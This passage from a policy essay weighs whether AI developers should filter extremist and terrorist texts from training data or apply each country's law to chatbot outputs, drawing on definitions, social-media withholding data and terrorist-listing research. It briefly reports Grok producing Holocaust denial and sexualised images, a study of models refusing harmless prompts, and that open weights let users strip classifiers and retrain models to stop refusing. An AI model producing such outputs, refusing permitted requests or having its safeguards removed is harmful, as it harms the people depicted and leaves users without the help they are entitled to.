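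Schmid's definition can cover governments that terrorise their own people, but Meserole and Byman's requires a non-state actor, partly because a test that included armies would depend on judgements about which regimes are legitimate. So a developer can't avoid a political choice by asking the experts. Under Schmid's definition, the developer might have to remove some official propaganda that it would keep under Meserole and Byman's.

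J. M. Berger's *Extremism* (2018) defines extremism as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without "hostile action against an out-group". Hostile action ranges from insults and discrimination to genocide. For violent extremism, Berger replaces "hostile" with "violent". Neither definition depends on what most people in a country think, so a majority or a government can be extremist too.

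Risius, Blasiak and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)*, take the opposite view and define extremism as distance from what is normal in a particular region at a particular time. They propose a scale with four levels: partisanship, fringe groups, violent extremism and terrorism. A group's level depends on signs such as how it talks about outsiders and whether it endorses violence. Companies can give each sign more or less weight to suit local norms or laws.

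This flexibility suits a social network, which can apply one setting in Nigeria and another in Norway. But a developer using the scale to filter pretraining data would have to pick one region's idea of normal, and so would still have to decide whose definition should govern.

### Texts without a group

Much extremist writing no longer comes from organisations. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, has designed a framework for classifying it that does not depend on who is banned. *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) draws on material from five sources, including more than a million messages from 208 white supremacist Telegram channels and a two-terabyte archive kept by supporters of Islamic State.

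The framework sorts the material into twelve categories by its main purpose, whether it is violent, and whether a group produced it. Instructional texts explain how to carry out attacks or other activities, ideological texts argue for a view of the world, and inspirational texts reinforce an outlook the reader already has. A manifesto that fits several categories goes in the one that matches its main purpose.

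The largest category on Telegram was inspirational material that was neither violent nor produced by any group. It included racist memes and music, but also pictures of classical art and photographs of traditional-looking women. The attacker in Norway had quoted mainstream British newspaper columnists in his manifesto. Before his attack, the Christchurch killer saved an innocent video of the inside of a mosque posted on a public Facebook page.

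Davey and colleagues concluded that intent and setting matter as much as content. They would treat an academic discussion group that shares Renaud Camus's *The Great Replacement*, a far-right French book, differently from a nationalist forum that shares the same text. They also admit that clumsy removal of non-violent material would have a "disastrous impact on freedom of speech". A developer can't easily tell the two settings apart once the book is plain text in a training set.

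Byman and Meserole's own proposal, a chapter in the GIFCT review, is easier to apply to text. They divide content into four tiers:

1. depictions of terrorist or extremist violence, and coordination of attacks;
2. promotion of such violence, including calls for future attacks and praise for past ones;
3. promotion of terrorist or extremist ideologies without a call for violence;
4. hateful or dehumanising ideas with no clear link to violence or to such an ideology.

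A moderator can often judge a text in the first two tiers without knowing who wrote it, but in the other two needs a clear link to a listed group or person. A list may matter even for a direct threat. In Byman and Meserole's example, a post calling for violence against a private individual would count as terrorist content if it came from the Hammerskins, a white supremacist group, but not if it came from an angry neighbour.

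A developer that wanted to avoid lists could therefore use only the top two tiers. The table compares that choice with the UN list and Scheinin's incitement offence, using three of the Harbour Front documents and two new ones.

| Text | UN list of al-Qaida and Islamic State groups | Scheinin's incitement offence | Top two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaida appeal for flood victims, with no mention of violence | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
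| Harbour Front communiqué urging more bombings | Keeps | Removes, if the bombs are meant for people and the text creates a danger of an attack | Removes |
| Anonymous manifesto urging attacks on mosques | Keeps | Removes, if it creates a danger of an attack | Removes |
| News report quoting the communiqué | Keeps | Keeps | Removes, unless the developer exempts news |
| Teacher's peaceful essay | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

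The top two tiers catch the anonymous manifesto, which the UN list misses, without catching the teacher's essay. However, they can also wrongly catch the news report. Byman and Meserole recognise that calls for violence can be newsworthy, satirical or useful as legal evidence, so they recommend lists of protected media and a way to appeal. Drawing up those lists would require another decision about whom to trust.

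### Someone still has to decide

Even with a shared definition of extremism, people or software must decide which texts fit it. When GIFCT staff interviewed its member companies in early 2021, the companies said that bomb-making instructions can look much like ordinary discussion on forums about hunting, military training or fireworks. GIFCT also warned that automated text-analysis tools wrongly flag more harmless material as passages get shorter. If an American company employs the people who label the examples, or writes the instructions for the language model, American assumptions may enter the definition even though no government wrote it.

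The same is true of lists, though, because someone has to decide whether an article that mentions Hamas supports it. A conduct-based definition at least lets outsiders test the decisions. A developer could publish the wording with a few hundred labelled documents, and people in Kenya, India and Germany could label the same documents and compare results. If they disagreed mostly about satire, the developer could change the instructions for satire. Outsiders can't test a State Department designation this way, since some of the evidence for it may be classified.

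Such a test would probably show the most agreement about direct calls to kill and the least about ideology. That is a reason to remove only the calls to kill, even though Davey and colleagues found that non-violent material helps extremist movements grow. They don't think such material should always be removed either, and one of their proposals is to flag it, leave it online, and look more closely at the communities that share it.

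## The case for keeping the material and applying national law to outputs

Even a filter that removed only calls to kill would impose one definition of extremism on every user. The alternative is to let no country's definition govern pretraining. The model would train on banned groups' writing along with everything else on the web, and the company would apply each country's law when the model answers someone there, so users in Munich and Ohio would talk to the same model under different rules.

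### Publishing, speed and knowledge

Most speech law concerns dissemination. Keeping material in a private training set does not disseminate it, but a chatbot's replies can reach the public. In February 2026, French police searched X's Paris office in a case that covers Holocaust denial posted by Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Holocaust denial is a crime in France but legal in the United States. Investigating judges took over the wider inquiry into X in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

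Output rules are also quick to change. When Britain took Hayat Tahrir al-Sham off its list of banned terrorist organisations in October 2025, a company with output rules for Britain could have deleted the group's name from them the same day, while one that had filtered the group's statements out of its pretraining data would have had to train its model further.

Making a new rule work can take longer than writing it. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised pictures of women and children, X said it would "geoblock" pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever they were illegal, DW reported. SpaceDaily reported that it was not immediately clear which countries that meant. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes made without consent were still on Grok's website in June.

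The last premise is that some people need a model that has learned the material. A historian may want to compare the Harbour Front's early and late communiqués. Moderators reviewing posts and investigators reading a suspect's messages need a model that recognises the Front's slogans even when the group isn't named. The output classifier also has to recognise the material to identify which replies to block.

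A company could instead train a specialist model for these users and filter the general one. Professionals could also paste documents into a prompt, but that doesn't help an investigator who has found an unfamiliar phrase and wants to know where it comes from.

Keeping the text in the training data doesn't help professionals if the model refuses to discuss it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding a claim of authority that the model couldn't verify made refusals more common, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French. A company that wants to serve investigators would probably do better to verify their accounts than to rely on them stating their authority in the prompt.

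### How a country's rules reach an answer

The service works out where the user is, usually from their IP address and perhaps from a billing address or phone number. It then loads that country's rules. A classifier checks the request, the model's draft reply or both, and if the draft breaks a rule, the service replaces it with a refusal and a notice. Much of the technology for this already exists. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the tools the company uses to enforce its own terms.

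The company has to give the model the user's location, because the model can't infer it reliably. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer a user's country partly from the language of the question, and that they can get it wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A user in Dakar who asks a question in French could get an answer based on French law rather than Senegalese law.

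The company in the earlier example is based in Arden and sells its model in Brell, which has banned the Harbour Front, and in Corvia, which has banned a peaceful campaign for a referendum in a river valley. Suppose each ban also covers speech in support of the banned group or campaign.

| Request | User in Arden | User in Brell | User in Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what the Harbour Front wants and what it has done | Answers | Answers | Answers |
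| Write a speech in praise of the Harbour Front | Answers | Refuses, with a notice | Answers |
| Make the best case for the river valley referendum | Answers | Answers | Refuses, with a notice |
| Help plan a bombing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The refusals in the bottom row come from the company's own rules, which apply everywhere. The refusal in Corvia is political censorship, and the system produces it by design. But that refusal affects only users in Corvia, whereas the union rule would have taken the campaign's writings away from everyone.

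The notice matters because readers may not otherwise realize that a chatbot has left something out. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that ChatGPT will mark each response from which it has omitted something for legal reasons, giving the type of information and the reason, and that adapting ChatGPT to a country won't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". It is hard to keep both promises in Corvia, because an account of the valley's politics that omits the case for a referendum is unbalanced even with a notice.

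### Withholding on social platforms

Internet companies have applied national speech laws based on users' location for a quarter of a century. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which were legal in the United States. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90 per cent if it also asked people to declare their nationality.

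In 2012 Twitter introduced a tool that hides an account or post in one country and leaves it visible elsewhere. Associated Press' *Twitter bans German neo-Nazi group* reported that Twitter first used the tool to hide the account of Besseres Hannover, a neo-Nazi group that Germany had banned, from users in Germany.

Other governments soon used the tool for their own purposes. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) describes 583,437 posts and reposts, drawn from a 1 per cent sample of all tweets, that Twitter had withheld in at least one country between 2012 and 2020. Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia accounted for 98 per cent of them. The accounts withheld in Germany and France seemed mostly to promote far-right ideas. In India the most common hashtags concerned Kashmir, and in Turkey they concerned the army's 2018 offensive against a Kurdish militia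 in Afrin. The peak in withholding in Russia coincided with the government's campaign against members of Hizb ut-Tahrir.

Most users whose posts a country withheld lived outside that country. Many of the users whose posts were withheld in Turkey appeared to be emigrants writing in Turkish from Germany or the United States. Their posts were hidden in Turkey but stayed visible where they lived, which is the result supporters of output rules want for AI.

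Withholding an account reduces its influence. Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025), in *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, compared 197 withheld accounts with 197 accounts of similar size that Twitter had not withheld. In the month after withholding, the typical withheld account's daily follower gain fell from 140 to 15, while the typical comparison account's fell only from 65 to 56. Likes and reposts for the withheld accounts dropped by about a quarter. Some Russian state outlets that the EU had blocked continued to grow because their audiences were elsewhere.

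Çetinkaya and Elmas also trained a classifier to recognise withheld accounts, mainly from the text of their posts. Given one withheld account and one ordinary account, it would rank the withheld one higher about 83 per cent of the time. An AI company could build a national output filter in the same way, but a filter trained on a government's past orders would learn to block whatever that government tends to suppress, whether or not the country's law forbids it.

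### What governments have done with the tool

India is the clearest warning of how quickly content restrictions can grow. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 28,000 items there in the first half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026).

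These totals don't measure political censorship. The Indian government attributes most takedowns of the past two years to financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. Meta's *India*, a report on the second half of 2025, lists "religious extremism & sectarian content" among the grounds for takedowns, alongside defamation, scams and manipulated media. But the Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital rights group, found that most of the material taken down after this year's youth protests was political.

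Faster compliance has made abuse easier. Since February 2026, Indian rules have given platforms three hours to obey an order. Meta has reportedly connected its systems to the government's portal so that orders take effect without an employee reading them (Iyer, *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, 2026). The government issued nearly 200,000 orders between March and July. In October, Instagram restricted a video with more than 11 million views in which police tried to detain a woman at a protest. A company that obeys orders automatically is also unlikely to catch a forged one. In November, X told an Indian court that police orders to block two free-speech groups were forgeries (Reuters, *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups’ accounts*, 2026).

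Between September and November 2026, Turkey ordered at least 4,947 X accounts blocked, including those of journalists and LGBTI+ groups, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026). The Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reported that the government cited public safety and that 21 rights organisations urged platforms to resist.

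Companies do sometimes resist. Twitter complied with fewer than a third of the removal requests it received in the first half of 2020. Meta restricted 23 of the 100 pages and profiles that Vietnam complained about, according to its *Case studies*. X withheld the campaign account of Ekrem Imamoglu, Istanbul's jailed mayor, but challenged the Turkish order in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu’s campaign account*).

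Resisting government demands carries legal risks, however. Meta restricted two videos by India's opposition Congress party that broke none of Meta's rules, explaining that if it refused, it could lose legal protection and its local staff could face criminal penalties, according to Scroll.in's *Two AI videos by Congress showing PM Modi with Gautam Adani restricted*. An AI company with an office in Delhi would face similar pressure.

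The ease of changing an output rule is therefore a weakness as well as a strength. A company that can add a rule in a day can't tell a government that its request is technically impossible, while a company without country-specific controls can at least say that it would have to build them. Supporters of output rules can answer that the damage is limited to that country and ends when the rule is removed. If a developer had turned India's orders into a pretraining filter, nobody in any country could have learned about the missing posts from the model.

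Notices telling users about restrictions may be the first thing to disappear. According to Meta's *Content restrictions*, the company usually tells users which authority asked for a restriction, but not in India, Brazil, Hong Kong and four other places, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account* (Jha, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the court asked the government why it couldn't show a blocking order to the owner of the blocked account. OpenAI would find it difficult to keep its promise of a notice in every affected response if a law required the restriction itself to be secret.

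### Where location rules fail

No company can apply a location rule to a model running on somebody's laptop. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the output classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing. A German firm that offers the model to the public can still apply German law to its own service, but people who run the model themselves don't go through such a firm.

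This gap is smaller than it looks for political text. A person who privately generates a speech in praise of the Harbour Front usually breaks no law until he publishes it, and he can then be prosecuted if the police can find him. Instructions for an attack, however, can do harm without being published. Developers of downloadable models therefore have good reason to filter out such instructions before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological weapons, and much less reason to filter out manifestos.

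Users of hosted models can hide their location with a VPN. Courts have not always required a block that nobody can evade. In the case of the stabbed bishop, the Australian judge declined to make X delete the video worldwide, even though Australians could use VPNs to get around X's block. A company could make evasion harder by checking identity documents, but stricter checks would stop citizens of Corvia who use VPNs to read about the referendum as well as Germans who use them to read Nazi propaganda. The checks would also leave the company with a record of the Corvian users' identities.

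Word-for-word copying is easier to control. Suppose the Front's communiqué has 1,000 words. The company stores a fingerprint of each of the 981 runs of 20 consecutive words and compares every reply with them. If the model changes one word in the middle, 20 fingerprints no longer match, but 961 still do. A translation or close paraphrase matches none of them, so the company would still need a classifier for those. It would also need exceptions, because German law lets a historian quote the text for research.

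The European Commission's worry about scale is harder to answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million replies a day, one request in 100,000 seeks something illegal, and the output controls miss 2 per cent of those. The chatbot would then give 20 illegal replies a day, or about 7,300 a year. Most would reach only one person, but Grok also posts its replies publicly on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in late 2025 and early 2026.

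Grok's failure shows how quickly weak output controls can lead to harm, but it is little help in judging how to handle national differences, since child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere. They are also illegal to possess, so the argument from dissemination doesn't cover them. In August 2026 a victim sued xAI, alleging that it had trained its AI on images of the victim's abuse. Jonniaux (2026), in *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok*, calls it the first case to target the model instead of its guardrails. An output rule is no defence to that claim. The nearest equivalents among extremist texts are attack manuals that are illegal to possess in Britain, where a developer can't rely on output rules to excuse keeping one.

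### A separate model for each country

A country could also train its own model and filter the data by its own law. If Germany did this, German voters would be responsible for the filter, and a mistake in it would not affect Brazilian users. Nobody would have to reconcile India's law on secession with Canada's.

The main obstacle to a country training its own model is cost. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop leading models and that most want to adapt an existing one. The company sells that service, so it benefits from the claim, but the expense of pretraining supports it. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a small, rich country can produce a model, though not necessarily one that people will choose over the best American or Chinese ones. A country with a little-used language would also have to train largely on foreign text, so it would still have to decide which foreign political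 material to keep.

OpenAI is testing a cheaper arrangement in Estonia, where a version of ChatGPT for students incorporates the local curriculum. This adds a local layer to a shared model, which is much closer to applying national rules to outputs than to applying a national filter to training data.

For dissidents, a national model is much more restrictive than a shared model with local rules on its outputs. China, which has its own standard for training data, already comes close to having national models. A dissident who gets past such a model's refusals may find that it learned little from the banned writers. With a shared model, what it learned from them is still there, and a VPN or a new government can make it available at once.

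Either system can also record who asked for what. During the protests in October 2026, India's government told Meta to immediately give law enforcement "information or assistance". A log of refused requests would be useful to the police. A foreign company can refuse to hand it over if it is willing to risk its business in the country, but a developer that depends on the government for its funding and licence is much less able to refuse.

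## Do terrorist lists follow violence or politics?

A developer that filters training data or outputs by a government's terrorist list trusts that government to identify terrorists. This is fairly safe if the list mainly names groups that kill civilians, but if it mainly names the government's enemies, the filter brings that government's foreign policy into the model. Researchers have tried to measure how much violence and politics each explain listing decisions, and the answer depends on whether they study which violent groups get listed, when groups are removed, or whether peaceful groups get listed too.

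### How a listing happens

According to *Combating Terrorism* (2015), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the U.S. State Department's counterterrorism bureau looks for groups to list and takes suggestions from other agencies and foreign governments. It then follows a six-step process that includes consulting other departments. Officials compile evidence, some of which may be secret, and the Secretary of State decides whether to list the group. Congress gets seven days' notice, but the group usually isn't warned because that would give it time to move its money.

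The group then has 30 days to challenge the listing in the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges look only at the government's file, and the government can show them the secret parts without showing the group. The court has held that it can't review the secretary's finding that a group threatens national security. After two years, a group can ask the secretary to remove it from the list, and the secretary must review any listing that has gone five years without a review.

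The statute allows a group to be removed from the list if the circumstances behind its listing have changed or if, regardless of what the group has done, American national security warrants it. The law therefore openly allows a political reason for removal.

In Britain the Home Secretary decides which groups to ban as terrorist, with advice from a committee of experts from several departments, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. Parliament can't amend it, so in July 2025 it had to accept or reject the ban on Palestine Action together with bans on a neo-Nazi network and a Russian white supremacist movement. A banned group can apply to the Home Secretary for removal and then appeal to a special commission. The commission can hear secret evidence, which a security-cleared lawyer representing the group's interests can't discuss with the group.

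### Which violent groups get listed

The most detailed comparison, *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation* (El Masri and Phillips, 2021), covers the lists of the United States, Britain, the EU, Russia, Pakistan and India. It starts with 566 organisations that used terrorism between 1970 and 2016 and records each group's attacks, victims, ideology, age, size and listings for each year. It then uses regression to estimate how strongly each factor is associated with listing when the others stay the same.

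To measure severity, the study scored each group's targets from 1 for infrastructure to 3 for civilians, and its methods from 1 for unarmed assaults to 3 for bombings, assassinations and armed attacks. Groups that attacked civilians were no more likely to be on a list than groups that attacked pipelines or police, except in Pakistan. More severe methods clearly raised the chance of listing only in the EU, and suicide attacks only in the United States.

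Two other factors mattered much more. The table converts the study's coefficients into odds. "No clear effect" means the result could easily be due to chance.

| List | Odds of listing if the group was already on the US list | Odds of listing if the group attacked there that year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 times higher | 37 times higher |
| European Union | 18 times higher | No clear effect |
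| Russia | 5 times higher | 31 times higher |
| Pakistan | 7 times higher | 49 times higher |
| India | No clear effect | 234 times higher |

Odds are not the same as probabilities. If a group had a 1 per cent chance of being on Britain's list, an earlier American listing would raise that to about 5 per cent, and an attack in Britain to about 27 per cent. The larger odds estimates are also very imprecise. India's could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to more than 1,500.

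El Masri and Phillips's figures show that violence matters a great deal to listing when it happens in the country that keeps the list. Deaths matter somewhat too: from 2003, when all six lists existed, a group that killed ten times as many people had odds of being on at least one list that were about 39 per cent higher. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the severity of attacks doesn't generally drive listing and that most countries follow the United States. They give the result on deaths little weight because it is weaker over the whole period since 1970, but most of the lists didn't exist before 1997, so the later years are the better test.

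The finding about American influence also has more than one explanation. The United States lobbied Canada for years to list the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group, and Canada did so in 2006, nine years after the United States. In other cases, allied governments may have seen the same intelligence. Either way, five governments that list the same group may not have reached their decisions independently.

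Groups with an Islamist ideology had about two and a half times higher odds of being listed, even after the researchers accounted for ties to al-Qaida and Islamic State. In 2015 the United States listed JRTN, an Islamist group in Iraq. It has never listed the United Liberation Front of Asom, a separatist group in north-east India that also attacks civilians and that the researchers describe as similarly active. A filter based on the American list would remove writing by JRTN but not by the United Liberation Front.

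The severity of a group's violence may matter so little because governments try to list groups early. Many groups on the American list are affiliates of al-Qaida or Islamic State that the State Department listed as soon as they appeared, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *How Do Governments Decide Which Groups Are “Terrorist Organizations”?* (2022). Listing groups early is a reasonable way to prevent attacks, but it makes a listing partly a prediction of future violence.

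Governments also leave out groups that kill many people. *How do governments decide which groups are terrorist organisations* (University of Essex, 2022) reports that India, Russia and Pakistan have never listed Boko Haram, which has killed thousands of people in Nigeria, or al-Shabaab in Somalia, probably because neither group threatens them. Most countries left the Taliban off their lists because they expected to have to negotiate with the group. A developer that filtered training data by India's list would therefore remove material from the campaign for a Khalistan referendum but keep Boko Haram's sermons.

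A larger study, Lee and Tominaga's *The Determinants of Terrorist Listing* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It examined 504 groups and the lists of 35 countries. Governments were more likely to list groups that had attacked their interests, and more likely to list domestic groups than foreign ones. They also tended to list groups that their allies had listed, even when those groups posed no direct threat. Lee and Tominaga had suggested that governments might also use lists against rival states, but the main influences they report are security and alliances.

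Both studies cover only groups that had used terrorism. They can explain why a government listed one violent group and ignored another, but they can't show how often governments list groups that have never hurt anyone. El Masri and Phillips could match only 33 groups to Pakistan's list, which had 73 entries when they wrote. Some of the other entries had no match because of gaps in the data or differences in names, and nobody has counted how many were peaceful groups. Individual cases are the best available evidence on how often governments list such groups.

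### Mandela, the MEK and a group that may not exist

The African National Congress (ANC) led the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, and its armed wing set off a car bomb in Pretoria in 1983 that killed 19 people. In the late 1980s, the US Defense Department included the ANC in a book of terrorist groups. The ANC suspended its armed struggle in 1990 and won the country's first democratic election in 1994. But American immigration law still treated its members as terrorists, so Nelson Mandela needed a special waiver to visit the United States. Congress changed this only in July 2008.

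By then no one in Washington was defending the restriction. It had survived because it stayed in force until someone decided to remove it. A filter based on that watch list would have removed the words of Mandela, a Nobel peace laureate, 14 years after he became president. A definition based on conduct might also have removed some of his words, because in his most famous speech, at his trial in 1964, he admitted planning sabotage and explained why he thought it was justified.

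The Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group, killed Americans in Iran in the 1970s and later fought for Saddam Hussein against Iran. The State Department listed it in 1997. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the listing was partly a goodwill gesture to Iran's new president, Mohammad Khatami, who was considered a moderate. The MEK said it had renounced violence in 2001, and American troops disarmed its fighters in Iraq in 2003.

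A British commission ruled in 2007 that the Home Secretary's refusal to lift the ban on the MEK was "perverse", and the ban ended the next year. In the United States, the group's supporters paid former officials and politicians to speak for it. A court order in June 2012 finally forced a decision by giving the State Department four months to rule on the group's application to be removed from the terrorist list. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed it that September, citing its renunciation of violence, the lack of confirmed attacks for more than a decade, and its cooperation in closing its camp in Iraq. Both the listing and the removal had a basis in the group's conduct, but diplomacy affected when it was listed, and lawyers and lobbyists affected when it was removed.

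The East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) is a Uyghur militant group that China blames for attacks in Xinjiang. The United States and the UN both put it on sanctions lists in 2002, when Washington wanted Beijing's support for its campaign against terrorism. In 2020, when relations between the two countries were much worse, the State Department took ETIM off a separate list used in immigration cases, and China objected. The department said there had been no credible evidence for more than ten years that the group still existed.

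The UN still lists the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM). UN monitoring experts regard it as the same organisation as the Turkistan Islamic Party, which has had fighters in Afghanistan and Syria. Britain banned the party under both names in 2016. So governments disagree about whether ETIM exists as well as whether it is terrorist.

### Bans on groups that had attacked nobody

The clearest cases of listing without violence are in Russia. Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, set up the Anti-Corruption Foundation to investigate the wealth of Russian officials. In June 2021 a Moscow court banned it as extremist after a closed hearing. Prosecutors alleged that it was using liberal slogans to destabilise the country. Days earlier President Putin had signed a law barring people involved in extremist organisations from standing for parliament, and an election was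 due that September. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declared the foundation's American successor a terrorist organisation.

In November 2023 the same court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, again in a closed hearing. Nobody appeared for the defence because no such organisation existed. Within months a court in Nizhny Novgorod sentenced a woman to five days in jail for wearing rainbow earrings.

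This second ban is almost impossible to turn into a filter with clear limits. The movement has no website, leader or membership, so a developer would have to decide which texts belong to it. A blocklist of related words would remove medical advice, novels and news, as well as arguments for the ban.

Russia also lists violent groups, including Islamic State, which killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow in 2024. El Masri and Phillips found that attacks in Russia strongly predict a place on its main terrorist list. A developer that rejected the whole list because of Navalny would discard some sound entries along with unsound ones.

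### Three actions out of 385

Palestine Action lies between these cases because its members broke the law, but people disagree about whether that makes it a terrorist group. The British government's expert committee unanimously advised in March 2025 that the Home Secretary could ban it. She had received three further submissions by early June but hadn't made a final decision. On 20 June activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military aircraft, and she confirmed the ban the same day. The Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) sets out this sequence.

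In *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (February 2026), three High Court judges ruled against the ban on Palestine Action. They accepted that the group promoted its cause through crime, and nobody had disputed the Home Secretary's finding that it was "concerned in terrorism". But very few of its actions met the legal definition of terrorism, and the police could deal with all of them under ordinary criminal law. The judges also criticised the Home Secretary for treating supporters' liability to prosecution as an advantage of a ban, because they thought her own policy was meant to limit her power to impose one.

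In June, five Court of Appeal judges disagreed. They identified three terrorist incidents, at arms companies' premises in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, all involving serious damage to property. They found that the group operated through secret cells and that its attacks were becoming more serious and put people at risk. They accepted that the ban would discourage some lawful speech, but thought judges should give the Home Secretary considerable latitude on a question of national security. They also held that she had no duty to consult a group before banning it.

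The Supreme Court heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026, partly in private, and reserved its judgment. Palestine Action's lawyers argued that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism, while the Home Office relied on the property clause in the legal definition, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Police had arrested more than 3,000 people between the ban and the hearing.

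The judges mostly agreed about what the group had done, so more evidence wouldn't settle the matter. They disagreed about how much terrorism a group must commit before a ban is proportionate, and how far to trust a minister. Courts have not found that the government had a hidden motive, and the Court of Appeal had earlier held in *Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) that it was not arguable that ministers had used the power for an improper purpose. But a developer that borrows the British list takes one side of this dispute and applies that judgment to everything written about the other 382 actions.

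The United States sanctioned Palestine Action and two other European groups in August 2026, and the Treasury noted that Britain had already proscribed the group, according to JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026). El Masri and Phillips found influence in this direction too, with an earlier British listing roughly tripling the odds of an American one. If the Supreme Court overturns the British ban, the American sanctions will not lapse automatically.

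### Antifa and the Muslim Brotherhood

The Trump administration has changed which kinds of groups the United States looks for when it lists terrorists. In November 2025 the State Department listed four militant left-wing groups, one each from Germany and Italy and two from Greece. According to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. designates four Antifa-linked groups as global terrorists and foreign terrorist organizations* (2025), they carried out violent attacks in Europe. The wider antifa movement has no central leadership, as Bloomberg Government's *US Labels Several Foreign Antifa Groups as Terrorists* (2025) noted, so the four listings are weak evidence about most people who use the name.

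In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told officials from more than 60 countries that left-wing violence was a "blind spot" and that he wanted to refocus international counterterrorism on it (South China Morning Post's *US to focus counterterrorism efforts on left-wing groups, Rubio says* (2026)). Some evidence supports this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in September 2025 that left-wing attacks and plots in the United States were on course to outnumber far-right ones for the first time in 30 years. But the center also found that they had risen from very low levels and were much less lethal than right-wing or jihadist attacks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Building a worldwide campaign around this increase is a political choice.

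With the Muslim Brotherhood, the political decision came first. In November 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to report within 30 days on whether to list its branches in Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon, and to act within 45 days after that. They sanctioned all three in January 2026. The administration accused the Egyptian and Jordanian branches of supporting Hamas, and the Lebanese branch of committing violence itself by firing rockets at Israel alongside other militants. Egypt and Jordan, both American partners, had already banned their branches, which fits Lee and Tominaga's finding about allies.

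One of the August 2026 listings, Autistici/Inventati, would cause particular trouble for a site blocklist. The Italian collective provides web hosting and encrypted communications to left-wing activists, and the Treasury alleges that its users include the PKK. It has run its two main domains for 25 years, according to *The Server Called Paranoia*, a sympathetic history. A filter that blocked those domains as a terrorist group's websites would remove 25 years of pages by people who only used its hosting.

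### What lists do well

The strongest defence of these lists is that many of the groups on them have committed serious violence. Hamas led the attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. Islamic State enslaved Yazidi women and broadcast its murders. Few people would object to filtering these groups' recruitment material out of training data.

Listing can also weaken a group. By 2013 the US government had blocked about $13.5 million belonging to al-Qaida. The Court of Appeal expected the ban on Palestine Action to disrupt its recruitment and finances. But according to the studies that El Masri and Phillips review, listing seems to reduce terrorism only by certain groups, such as younger ones, those that depend on donations and those based in countries allied with the United States.

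These benefits mostly come from freezing bank accounts and prosecuting supporters, which a training data filter doesn't do. A filter might still hinder recruitment by making a model worse at producing propaganda, but that depends on how removing the text affects the model and has little to do with how well the list works as a sanction. So a government can have good reasons to list a group even when a developer has no good reason to delete text that mentions it.

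### Delisted 37 days too late

The terrorist listing of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which now governs Syria, ended just after a developer might have frozen its training data. It is a good example of such a listing because it had a strong basis in violence. The State Department first listed HTS's predecessor, the Nusra Front, in 2012, and blamed it for nearly 600 attacks in just over a year. The American listing covered both names.

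President Trump promised to lift sanctions on Syria in May 2025, and the State Department revoked the terrorist listing of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham on 8 July. It cited that promise, the group's announcement that it had dissolved, and the new government's commitment to fight terrorism. The group had changed mainly by becoming a government the United States wanted to work with. As recently as March, about 1,400 people, most of them Alawite civilians, had died in massacres on the Syrian coast, and UN investigators found that members of the government's forces took part.

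Suppose a developer froze its training data on 1 June 2025 and removed every document that named a group on the State Department's list. The numbers here are invented, but the dates of the listing are real. The data contains 40,000 documents that name HTS or the Nusra Front:

- 1,000 by the group itself, from claims of suicide bombings in 2012 to statements about running Damascus in 2025;
- 27,000 news reports;
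- 12,000 papers by academics, aid agencies and governments.

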